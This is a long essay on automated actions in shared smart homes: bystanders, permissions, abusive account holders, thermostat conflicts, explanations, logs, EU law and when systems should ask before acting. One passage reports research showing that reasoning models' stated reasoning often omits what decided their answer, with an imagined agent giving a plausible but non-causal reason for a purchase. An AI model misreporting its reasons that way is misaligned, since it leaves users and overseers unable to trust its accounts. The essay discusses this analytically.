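Real households can reverse these typical positions. In one of the Taiwanese families, Google Home understood eight-year-old Henry best, then his sister, then his father, and his mother least. When it didn't respond to her, she asked Henry to repeat the command. Henry proposed that the assistant should recognise ten voices instead of the two the family had set up.

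Researchers call people who neither own the devices nor are their main users *bystanders*. Yao, Basdeo and colleagues, in *Privacy perceptions and designs of bystanders in smart homes*, asked them about their privacy concerns and ideas for better designs, because earlier studies had mostly asked owners and users. Guests are often unaware of the devices, according to *How to Respect Bystanders' Privacy in Smart Homes* (2024), which reports three design workshops with ten participants. Bernd, Frik and colleagues (2019), in *Smart Home Bystanders*, also count nannies, carers for the elderly and cleaners as bystanders, and point out that makers design privacy controls, if they provide any, for end users.

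*Who Cares?*, a much larger survey from 2025, presented 761 people in the United States with imagined situations involving domestic work, shared housing, an overnight visit and an Airbnb rental. Respondents found it more acceptable to share a log of interactions with a device than to share audio or video. Respondents cast as owners favoured different protections from those cast as bystanders, so a maker who consults only its customers will probably build the wrong ones for bystanders. Like most research on bystanders, the survey concerns data, so it doesn't show whether guests mind a device acting on its own, for example by lowering the heating while they sleep.

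In rented homes, the account holder may be someone who doesn't live there. *On the Principle of Accountability* reports from interviews that landlords remotely read smart-speaker transcripts or watched security camera footage. In some homes, the main user prevented the others from changing the thermostat.

Products rarely reflect these differences. Researchers at Ruhr-Universität Bochum found that devices seldom offered any role besides an administrator, who may do everything, and a guest (*More rules for the intelligent household*). *KRATOS* (2019) likewise found that most platforms gave a person either full control or none. Neither arrangement suits a nanny who needs to use the heating but should not have access to the camera recordings.

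European data protection law leaves a gap here too. The GDPR exempts individuals who process personal data in a purely personal or household activity, but a manufacturer can't claim this exemption. *On the Principle of Accountability* considers a smart thermostat in a guest room that sends readings to the vendor's server, where only the homeowner can see them. If the exemption covers the homeowner, he needn't tell his guest about the data collection. It is then unclear whether the vendor has to, since one can read the exemption as removing the duty to inform altogether or only for the homeowner.

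### A month with separate permissions

An obvious remedy is to give everyone their own account with suitable permissions. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, built an app that did this and tested it for about a month in seven households near Seattle, with 19 active participants.

An administrator could give each person a role (administrator, child or guest) or let someone control a device only when they were near it. People without permission for a device could still use it if an authorised person was nearby. They could also send a request through the app to a more privileged user, who approved or denied it immediately.

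Most households tried the restrictions for a few days and then settled on the least restrictive setting. The exception was a flat of three roommates, who each reserved control of their own bedroom light. They found this comforting, although none of them ever tried to switch off anyone else's light. In another household, a woman gave her husband the "child" role because he had once accidentally paired some devices several times. She also wanted their nanny to have control only while in the house, but adding the nanny was too much trouble, so the nanny never got the app. A participant in a third household let her mother-in-law use the Amazon Echo instead of the app, and the Echo bypassed all the restrictions.

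The participants' main explanation was that they trusted each other. That is believable, and it counts against the idea that every home needs elaborate permissions. But these were cooperative households that had answered an advertisement for people interested in smart homes, and only one had a connected thermostat. The app also let an administrator restrict the nanny without giving the nanny any way to restrict the administrator.

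Zeng and Roesner suggest letting anyone who is physically near a device use its basic functions, as with an ordinary light switch. Geeng and Roesner want designers to keep mechanical switches. A dial in the back bedroom would probably help Ruth more than an account, because Maria would have to set up the account for her.

### When the account holder is the danger

Zeng and Roesner left abusive households out of their study and acknowledge that their app would not protect anyone from a malicious administrator. In such households, one partner may use the system for *coercive control*, a pattern of behaviour that dominates and isolates the other. In July 2018, researchers from a University College London (UCL) project on gender and connected devices published guidance for organisations that support victims. CR-online, reporting on the guidance, noted that connected locks, speakers, thermostats,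 lights and cameras can all be used for harassment, monitoring and revenge.

An abuser can do harm without hacking anything, through the ordinary user interface and with a password he legitimately holds. Leonie Tanczer, who leads the UCL project, calls this kind of perpetrator a "UI-bound adversary" in slides for a talk published by the Foundation for Science and Technology. Systems that act unprompted make the abuse easier to hide. According to Zeng and Roesner, abusers have harassed their victims by remote control and passed it off as automatic behaviour. If the heating in a house often changes by itself, a victim whose heating turns off at two in the morning has little reason to suspect a person, and little evidence to show the police if she does.

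In May 2018 a court convicted Ross Cairns of stalking and harassment in one of the first such cases to involve connected home technology. He said he had accessed ELAN, the home's control system, remotely, but only to switch lights on or off or adjust the television's volume. Those are ordinary uses of the system, so his defence is hard to disprove without a record of who did what. An appeal court later quashed the stalking conviction but upheld the one for harassment, and he was not allowed to contact the victim for three years, Vice reports.

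A detailed activity log can help protect a victim of domestic abuse, but it can also help her abuser track her. If the log records that someone lowered the heating from a phone outside the house, she can prove that neither the weather nor the software was responsible. An abuser who receives a notification whenever the front door opens, however, can work out where his victim is, as UKRI's *Investigating the impact of technology on domestic abuse* explains. Leaving the door out of the log would not fully solve this, because a record that someone turned the heating up at three in the afternoon also shows that she was at home.

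So the protection depends on who can read the log and who can delete it. If the abuser holds the account and only the account holder can do either, the log helps only him. A safer design would let each occupant see remote changes that affect her, keep occupants' movements out of the shared record, and stop the account holder from erasing entries about his own actions. Nobody has shown that this works in a violent home, and the UKRI project describes attempts at solutions as extremely rare.

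Removing the devices can escalate the conflict to violence and isolate the victim further, according to Privacy International's *Internet of Things provides new vector for domestic abuse*.

### Nineteen degrees or twenty-three

Most conflicts are much milder. Suppose Maria likes 19 degrees in the evening and Ruth wants 23, and the thermostat learned its evening target before Ruth moved in.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the software sets the target to the average of all the evening adjustments it has recorded. Maria has made 300, all to 19 degrees. Ruth now turns the dial to 23 once each evening, and Maria leaves it alone. After *n* evenings the target is (300 × 19 + 23 × *n*) / (300 + *n*). After a month, it is about 19.4 degrees, and it reaches the midpoint of 21 only after 300 evenings. If Ruth is too polite to touch the dial and puts on a cardigan instead, *n* stays at zero and the target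 stays at 19, just as it would if she were satisfied. A learner that gives more weight to recent adjustments would adapt faster, but it would favour whoever adjusts the dial most often.

Newer assistants could treat each person in a home separately. *PEC-Home* (2026) describes a system that keeps a separate dialogue history for each user and uses a language model to select the history that applies to the current command. This should stop Maria's habits from affecting how the system handles Ruth's requests. But the model needs a command to select a history, and nobody gives one before an unrequested action. The system also selects only one person's history, which doesn't settle what to do when Maria and Ruth are in the same room.

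The household therefore needs a rule, and the simplest is that the account holder decides, which means 19 degrees. This rule is predictable and suits an empty house, where the temperature affects only the bill and the pipes. But it gives no say to anyone who didn't set up the system, including a tenant whose landlord holds the account and has never stayed there.

If the last person to change a setting wins, Ruth can have her 23 degrees only until Maria turns the dial. Brandon and Ashley lived under this rule with their water heater. He capped it at 42°C to save energy, she raised it to 50 in winter, and he turned it down again, which she sometimes discovered after she had undressed. Eventually she gave in and checked the temperature before every shower. The rule leaves out anyone who is asleep, can't reach the control, or whose voice the assistant doesn't respond to. In a smart home, a change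 made by phone from the office also shouldn't override one made at the dial, and changes made by the software shouldn't count at all, or the schedule will override the residents' choice every evening at seven.

A negotiated range works if the ranges people tolerate overlap. If Maria accepts 18 to 21 and Ruth accepts 21 to 24, they can agree on 21. If Ruth's range starts at 22, no single temperature suits them both, and they have to divide the house by room or by hour. Angela's family did this without software. She kept the air conditioning at 27, and children who felt hot went to their father's room, which he kept at about 22. Negotiation leaves out people who weren't there, such as guests and later arrivals, and it disadvantages anyone who is afraid of the other party.

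A veto on safety grounds would let anyone block a temperature that endangers them or someone in their care. This matters for a newborn, like the one in the Texas case, or a frail older person. It wouldn't cover people who are merely uncomfortable, so Ruth couldn't use it to raise the temperature from 19 to 23 unless the cold were a risk to her health. Automatic vetoes also need reliable sensors. Henkel, Haesler and colleagues (2025) found that people preferred more automation in dangerous situations, but concluded that designers must handle false alarms carefully, or users will mistrust the system and feel they have lost control.

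The best arrangement for Maria's house probably combines these. The software may act on its own only within a range the regular occupants have agreed on, with a lower limit that protects the most vulnerable of them. Anyone in the house can override it at the dial. Maria decides alone only when the house is actually empty. When someone moves in, the software goes back to making suggestions until the household agrees on a new range. Hong and colleagues propose something similar, with defaults that lapse unless people reaffirm them and settings that show whose comfort they serve, but they haven't tested it.

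Software could help find the range. In *SHACR* (2026), a language model explains why two of a home's automation rules conflict and proposes a repair, but can't make the change without a user's explicit approval. In a shared home, the designer must also specify whose approval counts, because if only Maria can approve a repair, the household is back to the first rule.

### The person who has always run the boiler

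One might object that households have always had one person who controlled the heating while everyone else adapted, and that nobody called this a problem of consent. Some evidence supports the objection, since Brandon and Ashley's quarrel over the water did not require artificial intelligence, and the households near Seattle got by on trust and good manners.

But the person who ran the old boiler usually had to be in the house to do it, so he felt the cold he had chosen, and the others could complain to him in person. With an app, he can lower the temperature of a bedroom from a hotel, or after he has moved out, without being cold himself.

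Older timers also only repeated the hours somebody had set. They didn't adapt to one person's habits while the others in the home said nothing.

Most importantly, someone could explain a change to an old boiler. If Tom had turned it down, he would have known that he did it and why. When software lowers the heating because of a pattern it has found, Ruth can ask both Maria and Tom, and each can truthfully say they didn't touch it. People can also cause confusion by overriding the automation. One Taiwanese family used schedules for the air conditioning, but the visiting grandmother preferred switches and turned it off by hand. The next time, it didn't come on, and the others sometimes noticed only once the room was hot.

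## Noticing an action and understanding it

Ruth noticed the cold, but nobody in the house could explain it to her. An email did explain the detergent order, but Tom couldn't open the inbox it was in.

*Visibility* means that an affected person can notice that an action is planned, under way or done. *Legibility* means that the person also has enough explanation to know what the system did, on whose instruction and why. When a hall light goes off by itself, the action is visible to everyone in the hall but not legible, because they can't tell whether a timer, a sensor or someone with a phone turned it off. A purchase can be fully explained in an order history and still not be legible to Tom, who has no reason to look there and doesn't have the password.

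Noticing an action and understanding it both depend on the person and the moment. If Maria opens the app on Saturday, she can understand Wednesday's heating change, but Ruth could have used that information on Wednesday evening.

### The case for staying in the background

Designers have a respectable reason for keeping ambient technology quiet. In *Designing Calm Technology* (1995), Mark Weiser and John Seely Brown, of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued that people would soon live among so many computers that the computers would have to stop competing for attention. They describe calm technology as moving between the centre of a person's attention and the periphery, which includes whatever the person is attuned to without focusing on it. For example, drivers don't listen to their engine, but they notice at once when it makes an odd noise.

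Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards seem to demand the opposite in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001). They want any system that acts on inferences about people to be able to show those people what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it. They argue that people must be able to step in because sensors can't capture everything that matters about a social situation.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A driver can notice the odd noise only because the engine has been making an ordinary one. A thermostat that changes its target without a light or a sound gives people nothing at the periphery to be attuned to, so it is unobtrusive but not calm in Weiser and Brown's sense. A dial that glows amber whenever software has chosen the temperature would need no attention on most evenings, but on the evening in question Ruth could have seen that software had chosen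 the temperature and started from there.

### Channels, and the people they miss

A home system can let people know about an action in five main ways.

| Channel | When it reaches someone | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Light or text on the device | While the action lasts, if they look | People in other rooms |
| Speech | At the moment of the announcement | Anyone asleep, out of earshot or hard of hearing |
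| Phone alert | Within seconds, wherever the phone is | Anyone without the app, usually guests and children |
| Digest | Once a day or week, afterwards | Anyone not on the mailing list |
| Searchable log | Whenever they look something up | Anyone who suspects nothing or has no access |

An indicator light on the device works well for heating, because anyone who sees it can override the heating at the same spot. It can't be used for purchases, which have no device to put the light on.

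Speech reaches guests and children who don't have an account, but it's also the channel most likely to annoy them. In *Breaching the Future*, Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019) showed two focus groups, 32 people in all, fictional scenes about Donald, whose house opens windows, buys food and eventually sends his car away for recycling. One participant found voice intrusive and didn't want the house to address him while he was talking or busy. Another thought it would be embarrassing in front of visitors. A third imagined coming home with fifteen shopping bags and being asked about carrots. They objected mostly to advice and questions, so a short factual sentence about the heating might have bothered them less, although nobody in the groups tried one.

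The groups also expected the system to explain an action before or during it, and Nilsson and colleagues conclude that explaining it afterwards isn't enough. By that standard, digests and logs can only supplement the other channels.

People want both alerts and records when something goes wrong. In *A Room With an Overview*, Norval and Singh (2024) surveyed 126 people recruited online. They described mishaps, such as a smart window opening on a freezing night, and asked what respondents would want to know and how. Many wanted an automatic notification when the system detects a discrepancy, for instance between two temperature sensors. Others wanted a history log to find out why the window had opened and "whose fault it was". Norval and Singh also ran two design workshops, one with five survey respondents and one with six computer science students. Both groups' designs included a status indicator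 on the home screen and a log that users could read.

Participants gave these answers while imagining one incident at a time, without having lived with the alerts for a year, though one did warn of information overload. How soon people stop reading alerts depends largely on how many of the earlier ones were worth reading. Hospitals have the longest experience with this problem. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Some of those overrides were medically sensible, but a doctor who is right to dismiss most warnings gets into the habit of dismissing them.

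Suppose Maria's system sent an alert for each of its four actions every evening, and one alert in fifty called for a response. She would receive an important one about every twelve days, after dismissing 49 others. Halving the number of alerts wouldn't help much if the useful ones disappeared at the same rate. What would help is a rule about which actions deserve an alert. Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang (2021), in *Cases for Explainable Software Systems*, propose that the need for an explanation grows with the complexity and cost of an action and shrinks as the action becomes familiar. The landing light would then need a log entry and nothing more. The first time the thermostat decides that the house is empty since Ruth moved in, it should make itself noticed in the house. (Interrupting people also has a cost of its own, which matters for deciding when a system should ask first.)

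Familiarity is the least reliable of these criteria in a shared home. An action that Maria has seen forty times may be new to Ruth, so the system would have to track how often each person has seen it, which it can't do for someone it doesn't know is there.

### What, why, why not and what if

An explanation can answer several different questions, and an answer to one may be useless to a person who has asked another.

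"What happened?" is the easiest question to answer. The target temperature went from 20 to 17 degrees at ten past seven. "Why?" is about the cause, which here is that the software classified the house as empty. "Why not?" is about why something the person expected didn't happen. In an example from Sadeghi and colleagues, Bob loads the dishwasher at seven in the evening and it won't start, because he once set a rule to save electricity at peak times. A log of actions wouldn't help him, since the dishwasher did nothing. "What if?" is about what the system would do under other conditions, such as whether the heating would stay on if Ruth walked through the hallway once an hour.

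Sadeghi and colleagues also report a longer list, from Brian Lim and Anind Dey, that includes the inputs a system used and how certain it was. Including certainty could have helped Ruth, because a designer might have hesitated to let the system act on a verdict of "probably empty".

In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed more than 200 participants examples of a system's behaviour with different kinds of automatically generated explanations, then tested how well they understood the system. Explanations of why the system had behaved as it did led to better understanding and more trust. Participants understood the system less well when the explanations covered why it had not behaved in some other way, though they still performed adequately.

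That result supports the plain "because", at least for learning how a system works. But on a cold evening, Ruth only wants to get the heating back on and stop the same thing from happening tomorrow. "Why not" and "what if" may help her more with that, even if she ends up understanding the thermostat less well.

### One muted television, three explanations

In *SmartEx*, Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues (2024) built software that gives different people different explanations of the same event. Their example is set in an office kitchen, but it could easily happen at home. Bob has written a rule that mutes the kitchen television during a nearby meeting. Alice wants music with her lunch, but the television mutes itself again each time she unmutes it. Bob sees her struggling but doesn't realise that his rule is responsible, because he doesn't know about the meeting. On another occasion, Dana, a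 visitor waiting alone in the kitchen, hears the sound cut out although she has touched nothing.

The process starts when someone says "What just happened?" to a voice assistant, scans a tag or uses a screen. The software then fetches the household's or office's rules and the log of the last few minutes from Home Assistant, and picks out every rule that could have muted the television. For each one, it checks whether the rule's conditions were true at the time and whether the rule's other actions happened at the same moment. A rule that passes both checks is the cause. If none passes, the software returns no cause, as expected if someone had used the remote control.

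Next it selects how much to disclose: a full explanation, the facts that triggered the rule, the rule alone, or a simplified version that gives only the name of the person who made the rule. The choice depends on what the recipient is doing, how often they have encountered the situation, how technical they are, and whether they are an owner, a colleague or a guest. A template then turns the selected content into a sentence.

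Bob learns that a meeting is going on in room 1 and that the television is playing. Alice learns this too, along with the rule and Bob's name. Dana learns only that Bob has set up a rule and that it has just taken effect.

Alice's explanation makes the event fully legible because she learns what happened, whose rule it was, why it applied and whom to talk to. Bob's version is shorter because it assumes he remembers his own rule, which is doubtful, since he fails to make the connection at the start of the story. People forget rules and permissions, so leaving out the rule is risky even for the person who wrote it. Dana's version doesn't make the event legible because it gives no reason, though she can at least ask Bob. If Ruth counted as a guest, a system like this would tell her that Maria had set up a rule and that it had taken effect, but Ruth would still be just as cold.

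Guests should arguably get less detailed explanations. "The heating is down because Maria and Tom are both out" is useful to Ruth, but it shouldn't be read aloud to a stranger at the door. The order in which the software applies its criteria makes this protection unreliable. In the published description, a person's role comes last, and the software skips any criterion that would leave it with no version to give. An earlier criterion rules out the simplified version for anyone asking for the first time, so by the time the software considered that Dana was a guest, the version meant for guests would be gone and she would get a detailed one. The prototype did give her the simplified version, so it presumably departs from the description somewhere. In a home, the software should first apply the restriction that protects somebody's privacy.

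Sadeghi and colleagues tried the software in their own laboratory, without a user study. They also assume that no two rules are duplicates or conflict, though one would expect conflicts in a household such as Brandon and Ashley's, with its water heater at 42 or 50 degrees. Because the software responds to questions, it helps only people who have already noticed something.

### What would have had to be different

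A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have led to a different outcome. If the causal explanation is "The heating is at 17 because the house seemed empty", a counterfactual one is "The heating would be at 20 if someone had passed the hallway sensor", which Ruth can use to change the temperature.

Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, added such explanations to SmartEx. Their software searches for the smallest change that would have produced the outcome the person expected. It ranks changes the person can make above those they can't, such as the weather or the time of day, and discards any explanation that needs more than three changes. It ranks the remaining candidates higher for having few changes, involving recent events, causing few side effects on other devices, and removing unusual events.

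They then compared the two types in a study of 17 people recruited through personal contacts. In fifteen-minute sessions, each participant saw six illustrated scenes from a home and an office in which automation did something confusing. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation. In one scene, the air conditioning was running. The causal explanation was that it was sunny and all the windows were closed. The counterfactual explanation was that the air conditioning would be off if the door had been open for more than ten minutes and not all the windows were closed.

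Participants had no clear overall preference between causal and counterfactual explanations. They ranked the causal explanation first slightly more often, but they also ranked it last more often than the counterfactual one. They generally liked having no explanation least. They preferred causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change the situation and the explanation suggested something they could do. They rated the language of the causal explanations much higher, at 4.24 on average against 2.94. They rated the content of the counterfactual explanations as slightly more useful, at 3.65 against 3.53, but that difference is too small to be meaningful with 17 participants.

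The difference in language is the more solid finding, and a designer could act on it by rewriting the sentences. The other findings are suggestive at best, because participants judged explanations on slips of paper and didn't have to stop an actual air conditioner. The researchers also told them beforehand that every explanation was correct, which is fair in a study of preferences, but people at home have no such assurance.

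An example in the same paper illustrates that difficulty. Alice finds a lamp on that she expected to be off. Four rules affect the lamp, with priorities numbered 1 to 4, and when several apply at once, only the one with the highest priority takes effect. Two rules that currently apply turn the lamp on, one after 5 p.m. (priority 4) and one after sunset (priority 2). Another turns it off when the room is empty (priority 3). The software's explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. But under the rules as Trapp and colleagues state them, the lamp would still have been on, because one of the two rules that turn it on outranks the empty-room rule whether 1 or 4 is the highest priority. Even if the explanation were true, leaving the room would not have helped Alice, who wanted to sit there in the dark.

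### Confident and wrong

Ordinary users also have trouble predicting what a device will do when its rules conflict. *Locked or Not* (Yarosh and Zave, 2017) studied how people reason about a smart lock whose functions sometimes conflict, such as when one keeps the door locked for security and another keeps it unlocked for convenience. According to Norval and Singh's summary, 20 participants considered an imaginary lock with four automatic functions and predicted whether the door would be locked in 20 situations. They said they understood the lock, but their predictions were often wrong.

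Lana Yarosh describes one of the situations in a blog post, *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!*. You drive home with a car full of groceries and are still carrying bags in five minutes later. Is the door locked? The lock had just three rules for settling conflicts between its functions. Even so, no participant got every question right, and the one who came closest was a lawyer. (The 87% in the title can't be a share of 20 people, since that would be 17.4 of them, so it is safer not to lean on it.)

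People tended to assume that the lock would err on the side of locking. This mistake is worrying because they may go to bed believing that an unlocked door is locked. They would discover the opposite mistake when they tried the handle.

The rules were simple and the participants had them, so publishing a product's rules evidently isn't enough to make its behaviour understandable. Woźniak, Walczak and colleagues note in *Connecting the dots* that real homes add another obstacle, because the components are hidden and spread across the building. For a lock, a small light that is red when the door is unlocked would spare people the reasoning. The rules can go in the log for anyone who wants to know why the light is red.

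A log can leave people overconfident as well. Norval and Singh combined the designs from their two workshops into one interface and showed it, as a series of pictures, to 56 new people. In one story, somebody overseas was making a light bulb flash and change colour, and the log listed the remote requests. Only 37 of the 56 recognised a security breach, while most of the others suspected a technical fault. Just six people said they were not at all confident in their answer, so at least 13 were wrong but somewhat or extremely confident. People did better with a story about targeted advertising, where 51 of the 56 identified the source of the ads.

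The log in the bulb story was accurate. It showed "requests from abroad" but not that this meant "somebody else is controlling your light", and a third of the readers didn't work that out themselves.

### As simple as a thermostat

Some of Nilsson and colleagues' participants disagreed that people need to know far more about their homes. When one asked whether people would live in a house they couldn't understand, another replied that her house was too cold and she didn't know why. A third said that everyone lives in a house they don't understand, unless they know what goes on inside a gas boiler. The first answered that people do understand the thermostat, because it is really simple.

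Nilsson and colleagues conclude that people don't expect to follow a system's inner reasoning and have no practical need to. They want to know what it is doing, why, and on whose behalf. The question of whose behalf came up repeatedly. For example, if the house orders a spare part for the washing machine, the owner may wonder whether the choice is good for them or for the manufacturer. A participant who knew exactly how the software had compared suppliers could still not know the answer.

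The thermostat remark comes from a single conversation, and the participants were an unusual group: 20 university staff who came for a free lunch and 12 visitors to a technology festival. But it fits the other evidence on overload, and the conclusion is sensible. Norval and Singh's respondents asked for more technical detail, but they were reacting to something that had already gone wrong. Nearly half of those asked about the open window wanted to know which data source had triggered it. Most people can do without that information most of the time, provided they can get it when they need it.

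The participant was also thinking of an old thermostat. Nilsson and colleagues cite a study by Yang and Newman in which owners of the Nest, a learning thermostat, often had trouble understanding it. A dial is simple because it shows the temperature someone chose. When software chooses the temperature, the reading alone doesn't show why, so the makers have to explain it.

People can also understand an action and still find it unacceptable. The focus groups understood why a house would open its windows on a hot day, but they objected because nobody might be home, or because of traffic noise or large bees.

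### Causes and stated reasons

How far anyone can trust the "why" in an explanation depends on what kind of software chose the action.

A rule engine acts when readings match a rule's conditions. If the log contains the rules, the readings and the times, a program can reconstruct the actual cause, as SmartEx does, and another program or a patient person can check it. The lamp example shows that the reconstruction can be wrong, but also that an outsider who has the rules can catch the mistake.

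Software that includes a trained model is harder to explain. When a Google Home automation runs because a camera picture matched "Raccoon near trash bin", a log could show that the model found a match and that the rule then ran, but this would not explain why the model found a match. Similarly, a learning thermostat's sensor readings do not by themselves explain why it classified a home as empty.

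A user who notices a language-model agent's action may understand none of the decision behind it. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, connected such agents to Home Assistant. In one of their designs, the model repeatedly writes a thought, chooses an action and its details, and receives the result. The software adds all of these to a running record before the next round. The parts of this record deserve different degrees of trust. The logged action and result record events that the surrounding software can confirm. The thought is text that the model generated, and the record alone doesn't establish that the thought led to the action.

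A model's written reasoning can be fluent and relevant but leave out what decided its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic showed this outside the home in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions, then checked how often models that had evidently used a hint mentioned doing so in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now well behind the current ones, so the percentages may not hold for today's assistants.

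In a home, this would be hard to spot. An agent might order a more expensive detergent and give "better value per wash" as its reason, when a promotional line on the shop's page had tipped the choice. The stated reason may even be true, so Tom could check the price per wash and accept an explanation that had played no part in the decision.

A better test is to run the decision again with one input changed. If the agent still picks the same detergent without the promotional line, the line probably wasn't decisive. Such agents can behave differently each time, so one rerun isn't enough. The test also requires that the system has saved everything the model received and that the company still runs the same version of the model. Few households would do this for a bottle of detergent, but a manufacturer could test a sample of actions and publish the results.

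A log should list the inputs and commands separately from the model's own account of why it acted, with a label on each. When a limit outside the model stops an action, the failure can be explained with certainty. For example, if Google blocks an agent's command to unlock the door, the block explains why the door stayed locked, even if the agent gives a different reason.

### What European law gives access to

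The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, entitles users of a connected product to the data it generates, free of charge and with the metadata needed to interpret it. If users can't access the data directly, the company that holds it must provide it on request without undue delay. Manufacturers must build in direct access where relevant and technically feasible, but only for products placed on the market after 12 September 2026.

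Maria could use this right to obtain the motion readings and probably the changes in target temperature. She might not get the most important item, the inference "house empty". The Act's recitals exclude information that a company infers or derives from the data through additional investment, for instance with proprietary algorithms, and a thermostat maker could argue that this inference qualifies. Sensor readings alone also don't explain an action, and a company can comply with the Act without notifying anyone of an action or giving a reason for it.

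Ruth's position is weaker. A "user" under the Act is someone who owns the product, has a contractual right to use it for a time, or receives the related service. A tenant who rents a flat with its thermostat may well qualify, but Ruth, a mother-in-law living in the family's home, probably doesn't. She could ask the manufacturer for her own personal data under the GDPR, though she might struggle to show that readings stored under Maria's name are about her.

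Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, deals with transparency but doesn't require an account of actions already taken. Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The article also covers artificially generated content, deepfakes and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features. If an assistant telephones the dentist to move Maria's appointment, Article 50 gives her no right to learn that the call took place, although the receptionist must be informed that the caller is a machine. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation, but only of certain decisions based on listed high-risk systems, and the list doesn't include home thermostats or shopping assistants.

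The law would help Maria reconstruct part of an action if she already suspected something, but whether anyone notices and understands an action when it happens is still largely up to the manufacturer.

### A model log entry

A useful entry needs to include the action, its time and origin, the permission it relied on, the reason for it, how to undo it, and the deadline for undoing it. Entries for two of the actions in Maria's house could look like this.

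| | Heating | Detergent |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Target for the whole house lowered from 20 to 17 degrees | One bottle of laundry detergent ordered |
| Time | Wednesday 14 January, 19:10, in force until 22:00 | Wednesday 14 January, 21:30 |
| Origin | Thermostat software; no command from a person or outside company | Shopping service, from a pattern in past orders |
| Permission relied on | "Save energy when everyone is out", switched on by Maria in October 2024 | "Reorder household supplies", switched on by Maria in March 2025 |
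| Reason | No movement in the hallway since 17:10, and both registered phones away. Software concluded that the house was empty. No sensor in the back bedroom. | Last order on 9 December; usual gap 36 days. Purchases in shops not known. |
| How to undo it | Turn the dial or say "heating back to 20" | Cancel in the app or by replying to the email |
| By when | Any time until 22:00 | Before dispatch, about 06:00 on Thursday |

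The reason in each column separates what the system measured from what it inferred, and ends with something the system could not determine. That last part would be the most useful to the people in the house. Ruth would see straight away that the thermostat could not detect her, and Tom would see that nobody had counted his bottle.

The entry includes the permission so that readers can compare it with the action. Maria agreed to savings when everyone is out. Ruth was in, so the entry itself shows that the action went beyond what Maria had permitted.

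For an agent, the reason would need two lines, one for the information the model received and one for the explanation it gave, marked as unverified. The heating entry should also appear on the thermostat, where Ruth can read it without an account. The last line matters more for the detergent than for the heating, because if Tom first sees the entry on Thursday afternoon, the cancellation option it describes will have expired that morning.

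## When to ask and when to act

Even if the log entry about Maria's dental appointment had been perfect, she might not have seen it until after the dentist's office had given her old slot to someone else. Asking her first would have prevented that, but it would also have interrupted her at work, and an assistant that checks every step with her saves her very little.

Designers have three main options. In a *confirmation model*, nothing happens until the user says yes. Maria gets the message "Move your dentist appointment from Thursday to Tuesday at ten?", and if she never sees it, the appointment stays where it is. In an *objection model*, the action goes ahead unless the user says no within a set time, so the message would be "Your dentist appointment will move to Tuesday at ten unless you cancel the change by nine." A system *acts alone* when it gives nobody a chance to answer beforehand,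 even if it reports afterwards.

Asking a user to confirm an action and giving her a chance to object can look almost the same on a screen, but they have different results when she doesn't respond. If the system proposes giving up Maria's Thursday appointment while she is in a meeting with her phone in her bag, she keeps the appointment if the system has to wait for her confirmation. If it goes ahead unless she objects, she loses the appointment without seeing the message.

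### LookOut and the calendar

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives an early and still useful answer to when software should ask, using scheduling as the test case. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that worked on top of the email and calendar program Outlook. "Mixed-initiative" means that the user and the software share a task, and either can start it.

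When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. Horvitz initially trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or acted without asking, depending on the estimate and on the benefits and harms of acting.

If it went ahead, it looked for a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment form, which the user could correct and save. It interpreted dates relative to when the message was sent, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. If it couldn't identify a particular day, it displayed the most likely week. More generally, Horvitz recommends that software do less when it is uncertain, but do it correctly.

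At most, therefore, LookOut put a draft on the user's own screen. A current assistant that writes to the dentist may rely on a guess of the same quality, but its mistakes affect other people before Maria sees them.

LookOut's questions followed the confirmation model. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud whether the user wanted an appointment. It waited longer for an answer if LookOut had estimated a high chance that the user did, or if the user said "hmmm". If no answer came, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. In manual mode, LookOut could display a red check mark whenever it would have acted on its own. A cautious user could have watched the check marks for a month before letting LookOut act, a kind of trial that few home products offer today.

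### Working out the threshold

Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes: the software acts or doesn't, and the user wants the action or doesn't. He then finds the probability at which acting and not acting are worth the same. The calculation is simpler if doing nothing counts as zero. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, *a* the benefit if she does, and *b* the harm if she doesn't. On average, acting is worth

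*p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*

which is more than zero when *p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*). If the harm is nine times the benefit, the software should act only when it is more than 90% sure.

Now suppose the software can also ask, at a cost *c* for the interruption. If the user always answers, and answers correctly, the action happens only when she wants it. Asking is then worth *p* × *a* − *c*, which leads to two rules:

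- Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* > *c* / *a*.
- Acting alone is better than asking when (1 − *p*) × *b* < *c*, that is, when *p* > 1 − *c* / *b*.

The benefit *a* is not in the rule for acting alone, because Maria gets it whether or not the software asks first. So when a maker points out how useful an automatic action is, that justifies offering the action but not taking it without asking.

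In an invented example, the benefit of moving the appointment is 1, the harm of moving it wrongly is 9, and the burden of a question is 0.2. The software should ask if *p* is between 0.2 and about 0.978, and act without asking only above that. The threshold for acting was 0.9 when asking was impossible, so the option of asking a low-burden question raises the threshold for acting alone.

| Illustrative case (*a* = 1, *c* = 0.2) | Harm *b* | Bar for acting if it can't ask | Bar for acting alone if it can ask |
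|---|---|---|---|
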